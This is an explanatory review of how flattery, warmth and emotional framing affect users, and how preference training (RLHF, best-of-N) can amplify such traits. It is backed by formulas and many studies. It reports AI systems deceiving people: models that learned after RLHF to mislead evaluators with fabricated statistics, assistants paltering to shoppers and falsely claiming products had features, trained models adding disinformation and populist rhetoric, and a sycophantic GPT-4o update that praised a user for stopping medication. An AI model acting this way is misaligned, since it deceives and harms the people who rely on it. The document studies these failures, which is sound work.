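| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, probably because people already had their own view of what happened, but were still substantial for a single conversation. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 50% apologised or admitted fault after flattery, compared with 75% after criticism.

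People rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model that wrote them 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford News that users know models flatter them. Knowing this evidently gives them only limited protection. Labelling a reply as AI-written made people trust it less but did not reduce its influence on their judgement.

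The researchers varied style separately from content. In the first experiment, half of the replies were warm and human-like and the others were neutral and machine-like. Style had no detectable effect on whether people felt they were right or wanted to make amends. A friendly reply that criticised the user worked about as well as an impersonal one, so the damage came from what the flattering replies claimed. The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which is relevant information.

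Style did affect trust in one respect, as flattery raised people's belief in the model's integrity less when the tone was warm. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025), an experiment with 224 people, is consistent with this. A chatbot that complimented users and shifted its position to match theirs seemed less authentic and lost trust, while one that shifted its position in a neutral tone gained trust. Obvious flattery can make people wary, but agreement that sounds impartial may not. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair".

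The design compared endorsement with criticism, so it can't show how much each moved people from where they started. The researchers had considered a neutral reply, but readers often took neutrality as approval. Also, in the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault. Some participants may have been right to feel vindicated, in which case the critical chatbot misled them.

### Benefits of an empathic answer

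Randomised trials do support the benefits of empathy in medicine. *Effects of empathic and positive communication in healthcare consultations* (Howick and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 28 trials and found small improvements in outcomes such as pain, anxiety and satisfaction when practitioners communicated with more empathy or optimism. Those practitioners were human, and patients may respond differently to sympathy from a machine.

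Chatbots can produce text that people recognise as empathic. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023), Ayers and colleagues had health professionals rate answers to 195 questions from an online forum. The raters judged 45% of ChatGPT's answers empathic, compared with 5% of the doctors' answers. But ChatGPT's answers were about four times as long, and the doctors were volunteers replying in their spare time. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reported a similar result when comparing AI with trained crisis responders. In both studies, the raters were not the people who had asked for help.

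Heinz and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults either to use Therabot, a chatbot designed for mental health treatment, for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Symptoms of depression and anxiety fell further among Therabot's users. The chatbot also taught therapeutic techniques, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from its tone. Tone may still affect whether a distressed user continues the conversation long enough for any technique to help.

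### Warmth and accuracy in the same model

The best evidence on whether developers can train warmth without losing accuracy comes from a second experiment by Shi and colleagues. They built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples from the same kinds of task as the tests. In one version, every reply was warm. In the other, the tone depended on the task: direct for mathematics, logic and law, professional for medicine and safety, firm when a user was seeking agreement, and warm for emotional support.

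The uniformly warm models stayed within 3 points of the originals on trivia, misconceptions and medical knowledge. Automated raters judged the warm version the most empathic of the three in 17 of 18 comparisons. A model can therefore become warmer and keep its factual knowledge, at least when it practises on tasks like those in the tests. The practice itself may have protected the scores, and the researchers did not train a version on the same data without changing its tone to check this.

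Results were less encouraging on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. Uniform warmth lowered scores by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three models. When tone varied with the task, two models lost 8 and 6 points and the third gained 20. With only 125 questions, the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the pattern suggests that a model can keep its knowledge while becoming less likely to state it.

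The gains in empathy were also uneven. On a set of counselling questions, the models trained on warm ChatGPT conversations improved by 0.81, 0.05 and 0.94 points. With the smaller training set, which preserved accuracy much better, the changes were 0.14, −0.39 and 0.09. The smaller set may therefore have preserved accuracy partly because it did not make the models much more supportive.

An easier option is to tell a model when to be warm. Instructing GPT-4o-mini to be warm about emotional content and direct about facts kept its mathematics score within about a point of the baseline and gave it the best trivia score of the eight prompts tested. But even with the best prompt, the model gave the sycophantic answer 89% of the time.

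Both methods work best when a message is clearly either emotional or factual, though many messages are not. A parent who writes about a feverish child needs reassurance and a correct dose in the same reply, but the training data gave each kind of task a single tone. Emotional language can also make answers less accurate. When the researchers added emotional sentences to medical questions, the original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering the question.

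## How preference training can favour framing over substance

The warm models learned by imitating examples, but in preference training a model learns only from raters' approval. A rater who likes reassuring openings or moving stories may unintentionally teach the model to produce them. A few quantities in the training procedure determine how far this preference spreads and how much it reduces accuracy.

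### From votes to rewards

Suppose a model answers the parent's question about the winter treatment twice. One answer gives the plain figures, the other opens with a child struggling to breathe, and a rater picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of such choices and turn them into scores, usually with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a reward *r*(*x*, *y*), and the chance that raters prefer *y* to another answer *y′* depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

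$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

When two answers have equal rewards, the formula predicts that raters will choose each one half the time. When the rewards differ by 0.5, it predicts they will choose the higher-scoring answer 62% of the time, and when they differ by 2, 88%. The formula doesn't account for why raters chose an answer, so a vote for the emotional answer counts the same whether that answer was truer or only more moving.

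The reward model learns to predict these scores, so it can grade answers no rater has seen. When developers tune the language model towards high scores, they add a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here π and π<sub>base</sub> are the probabilities that the tuned model and the starting model give to each possible answer, and the KL divergence measures how far apart they are. Developers who tolerate more drift choose a larger optimisation strength β, which gives the penalty less weight.

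### When a trait spreads

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this procedure does to a model's behaviour. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by *e*<sup>β*r*</sup> and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If *g*(*x*, *y*) measures some trait of an answer, their first theorem gives the change in its average:

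$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\; e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

*Z* is the average of *e*<sup>β*r*</sup> over the starting model's answers. The result follows because the trait's new average is the old one with every answer weighted by *e*<sup>β*r*</sup>/*Z*, and subtracting the old average leaves a covariance.

The paper is about agreement with users' false beliefs, but its theorem requires only that *g*, the function that scores each answer for a trait, be bounded. The function could equally be 1 for answers that tell a story or appeal to fear and 0 for the rest. Such a trait becomes more common with training if it correlates with high reward among the answers the starting model already writes, whether or not any rater wanted more of it.

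The theorem becomes simpler if all emotionally framed answers earn one reward and all plain answers earn another:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times e^{\beta \times \text{reward gap}}$$

Preference training updates the probabilities of a model's answers in the same form as Bayes' rule, with approval in place of evidence. Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers are emotionally framed, with a reward of 1.0 against 0.5 for plain answers, and the optimisation strength is 2. Training multiplies the odds of an emotional answer by *e*, or about 2.7, which raises the share of emotional answers from 30% to 54%. The raters' preference is mild, since a reward gap of 0.5 means that they preferred the emotional answer in 62% of comparisons.

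Now suppose that each answer contains one checkable claim, which is true in 70% of the emotional answers and 85% of the plain ones. Training lowers the share of true claims from 80.5% to 76.9% because the model gives more emotional answers, even though neither kind of answer has become less accurate.

The reward gap and the optimisation strength affect the result only through their product, so doubling either one would raise the emotional share to 76% and lower accuracy to 73.6%. The result also depends on how common the trait is in the starting model. With the original gap and strength, a kind of appeal found in 2% of that model's answers would rise only to about 5%, and one it never uses would stay at zero. Stories are unlikely to be that rare, because the model learned from human writing.

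### Averages and extremes

Real answers of the same kind vary in quality, so their average reward is an unreliable guide. Shapira and colleagues prove that, under weak optimisation, a trait becomes more common if answers with it have a higher average reward than answers without it. If the Bradley-Terry model correctly describes the raters, the difference between the two averages equals the average log-odds of raters choosing an answer with the trait over one without it.

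In a hypothetical case, nine in ten emotional answers beat a plain one 60% of the time, while the tenth is so mawkish that it wins only 1% of the time. Emotional answers win 54% of the votes overall, but their average reward, measured in log-odds, is slightly negative (−0.09) because the mawkish ones score so low. Very weak training would make emotional answers a little rarer, but training at a strength of 2 would raise their share from 30% to 46%, because the model would drop the mawkish ones and write more of the others. A developer who checked only the average reward would wrongly expect the share to fall.

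Reward models can also pick the best of *N* candidate answers without any further training, as one did in the large British study of political persuasion. The theorem for this best-of-*N* selection replaces the exponential weight with a power of the answer's rank:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best of } N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\; U^{N-1}\big)$$

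*U* is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than this one. Only the ranking of the scores matters, so a tiny but consistent advantage can have a large effect. If every emotional answer scored just above every plain one, the system would send a plain answer only when all *N* candidates were plain. If 30% of the starting model's answers were emotional, the system would send an emotional one 76% of the time with four candidates and 99% of the time with twelve, the minimum in the British study.

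### Raters who also reward accuracy

In the example above, raters ignore accuracy. The table varies what raters reward, with the same starting model and optimisation strength. Each bonus is 0.5, so raters who give a bonus for truth pick a true answer over an equally emotional false one 62% of the time.

| What raters reward | Emotional answers after training | True claims after training |
|---|---|---|
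| Emotional framing | 54% | 76.9% |
| Emotional framing and truth | 51% | 90.1% |
| Emotional framing and truth, but they miss errors in emotional answers | 56% | 80.5% |
| Truth | 28% | 91.8% |

In the second row, emotional framing still spreads, but accuracy rises by almost 10 points. A bonus of only about 0.11 for true claims would keep accuracy at its starting level. With that bonus, raters would pick the true answer over an equally emotional false one just 53% of the time. When raters reward only truth, emotional framing becomes rarer because emotional answers are more often wrong.

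The third row is more worrying. Raters value truth as much as in the second row but assume that every emotional answer is true, so nearly all of the gain in accuracy disappears. Accuracy therefore depends on both how much raters value it and whether the framing makes errors harder to notice.

The calculation assumes that the tuned model can select its true answers as easily as its emotional ones. This assumption probably favours accuracy too much, because a model can adopt a tone on any question but may not know which of its claims are true. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they analyse an ideal case, with unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, and that real training may differ.

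### Testing the covariance

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief, such as a tentative wrong answer, to factual questions. For each resulting prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average reward. When they used best-of-*N* selection, agreement with the mistake rose on those prompts as *N* grew and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. Although the theorem also covers framing, the experiment did not vary stories, emotional appeals or tone.

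A second group reached the same covariance from biology. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the change in a trait at each training step follows the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next. For a trait that anyone can read off the text, the equation reduces to

$$\Delta T_t = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega_t, s)$$

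where *T* is the average level of the trait, *s* is its level in a given answer and ω is the factor by which the step changes that answer's probability. Their comparison is with the long-tailed widowbird. A long tail can become more common because it goes with other qualities that help a male leave descendants, even if the tail itself does nothing for survival.

In one experiment, a small language model was trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Nothing in the reward favoured deference, but deferring had often led to correct answers. Emotional framing could spread in the same way if, for example, the starting model's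 most thorough answers also tended to be its most heartfelt.

### What people vote for

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in answers from models of the time and another group rate the overall quality of the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

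The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models write assertively or cautiously, and checked a sample of the answers for errors themselves. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. This resembles the case in the third row of the table, with a confident tone instead of an emotional one. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), though good answers may simply have sounded more assertive.

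In newer data, people reward both accuracy and presentation. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged which answer had more of each trait. A trait's score equals the share of all comparisons in which people chose the answer with more of the trait, minus the share in which they chose the one with less.

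| Trait | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|
| More structured formatting | +0.17 |
| More verbose | +0.16 |
| More factually correct | +0.11 |
| More examples | +0.10 |
| More confident | +0.10 |
| Admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| More evasive tone | −0.07 |
| More concise | −0.09 |

These figures do not separate the traits, so a long answer may have won because it was more complete. The correctness score also depends on which errors Gemini could recognise. Still, the score is evidence against the assumption that raters ignore truth, and that assumption produced the loss of accuracy in the first example.

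Instructing raters to focus on substance may help. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes a dataset whose annotators received this guidance and wrote down reasons for their choices. Only 5.9% of the reasons mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned matters such as agreement with the user. But people don't always know what influenced them. Cohen's students, for example, attributed their views of a welfare plan to its details, when their party's position had largely decided those views.

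The HelpSteer2 comparisons show a small sign of the same effect. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found that an answer containing the phrase "rather than" had 1.37 times the odds of winning, after they adjusted for length. Few annotators would give the phrase as a reason for their choice. But it could also be more common in careful answers, which adjusting for length alone would not rule out.

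### Taking style out of a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks models with the same Bradley-Terry formula, using one score per model instead of one per answer. This gives its operators a way to estimate how much presentation contributes. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the organisation then behind the site added style to the formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

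The θ terms are the models' scores with style held constant. Each *z* is the difference between the two answers on one feature, divided by the feature's total across both answers and then normalised. Dividing by the total makes 20 extra words count for more when the answers are short. Each γ is the estimated effect of that feature on the vote.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual for normalised features, an answer one unit longer wins about 56% of the time against an otherwise equal opponent. Adjusting for these features moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th, Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

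LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. A model that explains its reasoning step by step writes longer answers and may also get more of them right, in which case the formula would attribute some of the benefit of being right to length. Adjusting the ranking for style could therefore also remove some of the credit for substance.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a follow-up from April 2025, comes closest to directly measuring the role of emotional tone in human votes. A model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative (angry or dismissive) to very positive (extremely enthusiastic). In direct comparisons, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and positive answers beat neutral ones 59% of the time.

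Part of the advantage of a very positive tone seems to come from the length and formatting of the answers. The coefficient for a very positive tone was 0.042 when the formula left out length and formatting, and 0.029 when it included them. With them included, the coefficient was −0.026 for a neutral tone and 0.238 for length.

The tone labels also mix presentation with content. LMArena (now called Arena) illustrates a negative tone with a wrong answer to a riddle about a girl's brothers and sisters, and people could vote against that answer just because it is wrong. Very negative answers did better than neutral ones, winning 54% of the time. Arena suggests that some users had asked the chatbot to insult them for fun.

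In Chatbot Arena, the person who asks the question also votes on the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes reward models more sycophantic than independent raters would, because people who hold a mistaken belief tend to prefer an answer that shares it. Askers may also reward warmth and appeals to identity more than independent raters would, since praise for a caring parent presumably works better on that parent than on a stranger reading the exchange. Nobody seems to have tested either idea.

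### Reward models that exaggerate

A reward model can favour presentation more than the people it learned from do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) isolated five features by rewriting answers to add length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The researchers then rewrote each altered answer to remove the added feature, so that both versions were rewrites. People and reward models chose between the two versions of 100 answers for each feature.

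The four reward models chose the answer with list formatting 89.5% of the time and the longer answer 60.1% of the time. People liked lists too, so the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the vagueness and jargon pairs. The vague answers made many broad claims ("Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition") instead of a few specific ones, so a preference for them rewards answers for seeming informative rather than for their content.

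Across all five features, having more of the feature correlated at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The models may have learned this preference from small imbalances in their training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers used jargon, raters chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time, and for list formatting the figure was 65.5%. Jargon may have come with expertise in the original answers, but a model that learns to reward jargon will also reward it when someone adds it to an answer that is no better.

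Zamaraeva and colleagues tested whether reward models favour "rather than" clauses. They took sentences containing such a clause from research papers and replaced the clause with one of about the same length that drew no contrast. Four reward models scored the original higher in 67% to 71% of cases. Yet Tülu 3, an open model, used the phrase no more often in papers it wrote after preference training than in those it wrote before, so a reward model's preference does not always appear in what a model writes.

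### The missing evidence on stories and fear

Very little of this evidence concerns narrative or emotional appeals. The studies of votes and reward models mostly measure length, formatting, confidence and flattery. The tone labels in Chatbot Arena come closest, but enthusiasm is very different from fear or guilt. None of the results shows whether raters prefer facts told as a story to the same facts without one, and the theorem's implications for narrative depend on whether they do.

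Researchers could fill the gap with the rewriting method in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study. They could turn plain answers into stories or warnings that contain the same claims, turn those back into plain answers, and test which versions people choose and which ones reward models score higher. Including some answers with errors would also show whether a story makes a mistake as hard to notice as a confident tone does.

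### When the raters are models

Developers increasingly use language models as raters, which could change the kind of framing that training favours. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes it. Eight models played the part of the original poster and judged whether each reply would change their view. Of the replies that relied only on emotion, 41.7% had changed the human poster's view, but the models said they would be persuaded by only 24.3% on average.

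Such replies made up 1.0% of the data, or about 60 replies, so the human figure could easily be 12 points too high or too low. The models did not discount emotion when it was combined with other appeals. For replies that also used logic and an appeal to credibility, such as professional expertise, the models answered that they would be persuaded 65.9% of the time, compared with 57.1% for people. Assertive wording was associated with success among people but made no clear difference to the models.

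AI raters may therefore reward bare emotional appeals less than people do and signs of authority more. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, commercial models acting as judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Findeis and colleagues also examined a dataset in which GPT-4 Turbo and four groups of human raters had judged the same answers. Human experts had the weakest preference for verbose answers (0.30 and 0.32 on the wins-minus-losses scale), followed by non-experts (0.37) and GPT-4 Turbo (0.38). GPT-4 Turbo also had the strongest preference for formal language.

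None of this shows how AI feedback would rate a moving story. The models in the ChangeMyView study predicted whether a reply would change someone's mind, and a model that predicts an emotional reply will fail to persuade might still rate it as the better answer to a worried parent.

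## What models do after training on approval

In theory, training makes a trait more common if it is associated with high reward, whether or not the raters wanted it. The most direct test is to compare the same model before and after training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* and had people judge the results.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small model that is now several generations old, to answer questions about long passages by picking one of two options and arguing for it. They then applied RLHF, with a reward model based either on votes from Chatbot Arena or on people's judgements of similar arguments. They trained a second small model to write programs. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, which resembled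 the tests people wrote when checking code.

Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. The table shows their mistakes before and after RLHF.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs that people accepted | Mistaken judgements overall |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
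| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

RLHF raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. In the second row, people did worse than chance. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often. The harm therefore came from the flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

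The reading model also made up evidence before RLHF, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer, and its arguments sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and its made-up evidence was more convincing. In one answer about academic publishing, it supported the wrong option with fabricated statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

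Time pressure probably made the problem worse. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. The evaluators had only three minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject is in a similar position, unlike an expert with time to check the answer.

### Selling to a shopper who can't check

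A year later, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a model that had information its user lacked. The title of their paper, *Machine Bullshit*, comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech that is indifferent to the truth. In their marketplace task, a shopper wants a product with a particular feature but can see only the prices of three options. The assistant can see a list of each product's features, although some entries are blank.

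In one example, the shopper needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Two of the listed vacuums have one, at $302 and $363. A third costs $268, but the list doesn't specify its filter type. Before RLHF, the assistant recommended the $302 vacuum. Afterwards, it recommended the $268 one as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement" and called it a popular choice among customers, without mentioning that the filter type was unknown.

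OpenAI's o3-mini judged whether each answer contained any of four kinds of misleading language. Weasel words are vague qualifiers such as "some experts say", and empty rhetoric is fluent language that adds no substance. The table shows how much more common each kind became after RLHF.

| Kind of language | Marketplace | Advice and recommendations | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paltering | +57.8 | +7.9 | +4.1 |
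| Unverified claims | +55.6 | +9.4 | +4.2 |
| Empty rhetoric | +39.8 | +9.4 | +6.1 |
| Weasel words | +26.8 | +9.9 | +9.8 |

Liang and colleagues don't say whether these percentages are relative increases or percentage points. They are probably points, because the charts plot the share of answers with each kind of language. The increases on the other two tests were much smaller, probably because the models were trained on shopping conversations and these tests measured how far the behaviour carried over.

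The figure for paltering is less certain than it looks. Ten people judged each of 30 scenarios and barely agreed on which answers contained paltering. o3-mini matched the majority's verdict 70% of the time on paltering and 90% on unverified claims. It always matched when at least eight of the ten agreed.

A simpler measure avoids most of this subjectivity. The researchers recorded how often Llama 3 8B told shoppers that the cheapest product had the feature they wanted. When the product list left the feature blank, the share of answers making this claim rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the list showed that the product lacked the feature, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. This is a change in informational content, because a fact-checker with the list could mark the claims as false.

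The researchers also tested whether the model had lost track of the facts. They asked it directly whether a product had the feature and recorded *p*, the probability it gave to "yes". They then compared this with *y*, which is 1 if the assistant told the shopper that the feature was present and 0 if it told them it was absent:

$$\text{Bullshit Index} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

Here *r* is the correlation between the assistant's claims and its answers to direct questions. An index near 0 means the claims closely track those answers, and an index near 1 means they are almost unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. After RLHF, what the model told shoppers depended less on its direct answers, although it had not become much more confused about the products.

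In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the training feedback in place of humans. It played the shopper and chose the better of two conversations before receiving any information about whether the product met the shopper's needs. The researchers scored each outcome −1 if the shopper bought a product without the required feature, 0 if the shopper bought nothing, and up to 1 if the product had the feature, with 1 for the lowest available price. In one experiment, satisfaction rose steadily during training while the average score fell below zero, so on average the shopper would have done better to buy nothing.

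In this task, therefore, the seller knows more than the buyer, the buyer can't check the seller's claims, and the seller is rewarded for the buyer's immediate satisfaction. Real shoppers leave reviews and return products, but a developer who trains on ratings collected at the end of a chat would miss both.

The most relevant result for framing is a regression of purchase scores on the four kinds of language. After RLHF, paltering was associated with a purchase score 0.89 lower, compared with 0.49 lower before training. Unverified claims were associated with a drop of about 0.5 both before and after. Empty rhetoric had no measurable effect, even though it became far more common after RLHF. Shoppers made worse purchases when the assistant left out or made up facts, but flowery language alone did them no detectable harm.

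### Simulated customers, voters and followers

Appeals to anger or loyalty may work better on voters and social media users than on people shopping for a vacuum cleaner. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. They prompted the models to stay faithful to a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article.

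For each item, a model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 simulated people picked the one they preferred. GPT-4o-mini played all 20 using short character profiles, including one for Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The simpler training method taught the model to imitate the winning versions. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments.

According to the paper's abstract, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, 4.9% more votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour.

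The gains are in percentage points, so "6.3%" means that the trained model won about 56% of contests against its untrained version. The harms are relative increases, often from very low rates. The sales and election figures combine results from different models or training methods. The table gives the results for text feedback alone.

| Task | Measure | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
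| Sales | Contests won | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| Sales | Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Contests won | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| Elections | Populist language | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Elections | Figures not in the source | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Contests won | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| Social media | Figures not in the source | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
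| Social media | Encouragement of unsafe acts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

The 14% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. The rise in social media disinformation is larger, from about 17 posts to 49, but it occurred in only one of the two models. The other model, Llama, wrote posts that became more popular while containing fewer invented figures. A post also counted as disinformation merely for including a number missing from the source. One such post reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave at least 78.

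The increase in populist language is the most direct evidence in these studies that approval can favour an emotional or identity appeal. One campaign statement described the candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution" before training and referred to "the radical progressive left's assault" on the Constitution after training. The increases were modest, but they appeared in both models, with both training methods, and again when El and Zou replaced the character profiles with demographic ones. With the demographic audience, however, election disinformation did not increase on average.

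Simulated voters may like such language more or less than real ones do. GPT-4o-mini may also prefer text written in its own style. El and Zou point out that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might reduce the harm.

El and Zou checked one result with humans. Thirty-eight people compared sales pitches for 49 products and preferred the trained Llama model's version in 56.2% of 925 choices, very close to the 55.9% in the simulation. El and Zou treated each choice as independent even though the same people and products recur, so their calculation overstates the certainty. The check measured which pitch people preferred, not whether they noticed or minded misleading claims. It covered only sales, so no humans judged the campaign statements as voters.

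### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case involving real users is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025 and soon withdrew it. When one user said they planned to stop taking medication, the chatbot replied, "I am so proud of you", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying", according to Goldman's *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025).

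According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

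OpenAI found that, besides flattering users, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. It produced these emotional effects mainly by agreeing with feelings users had already expressed, which is closer to sycophancy than to an emotional appeal.

OpenAI's pre-release tests did not catch this. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company released the update because of the positive user data, a decision it later called wrong. By Sunday 27 April, it had seen enough of the problem to change the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

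In its first statement, preserved in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. That fits the marketplace experiment, in which the simulated shopper approved of a conversation before learning what it had bought. But OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. It has not published results for a version without the thumbs-up signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem that signal caused.

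### Ordinary conversations

The training experiments used strong incentives, and OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days. The models people use every day have been through many kinds of training and sound quite different from a populist politician. *Spontaneous Persuasion* audited 6,000 simulated conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The opening questions came from Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and things people wanted explained. It compared the models' replies with the most popular human comments on the same posts.

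Logical appeals appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of the human comments. This is partly because more than a third of the human comments used no persuasive technique, while almost every model reply used at least one. Among the human comments that used one, about 36% made a logical appeal, still around half the models' rate. The models also cited evidence more often. Appeals to negative emotion were about 10 percentage points more common in the human comments, and testimony from non-experts, the category closest to a personal story, was about 8 points more common. Compliments were about equally common in both.

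Telling the models to be persuasive made the contrast stronger. They used more logical appeals and more framing (which the audit counts as a separate technique), and they prompted users far less often to reflect on the question themselves. If training had taught them that emotion works best, one might have expected them to turn to it here.

Mental health conversations were an exception. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies, compared with 19.6% across all topics, and compliments and positive emotion were also more common. Qwen3 used positive emotional appeals about 11 points more often than the average model, while Claude Sonnet 4 relied more on logic and evidence. Developers' choices therefore seem to matter, although the audit can't separate the effect of preference training from the effects of other differences between companies.

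The audit is also limited by its use of one language model to write the users' messages and another to label the techniques. It also counts any argument in logical form as a "logical appeal", whether or not the reasoning is sound.

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, tried to measure the quality of reasoning separately from its persuasiveness. Thirteen computer science students and nine AI systems (GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Mistral Medium, each in three set-ups) took part in 192 debates about government intervention in health, immigration and welfare. Under formal rules, a debater won on logic if the opponent conceded or withdrew their opening claim. People also read excerpts from the debates and chose the more persuasive speaker.

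All nine AI systems ranked above every student for persuasiveness. A student ranked first on logic, and students took five of the top ten places. Versions of GPT-4o and Grok-3 that could look up arguments in a database ranked first and second for persuasiveness but only 13th and 14th on logic, so the extra material seems to have made their arguments sound better without helping them win.

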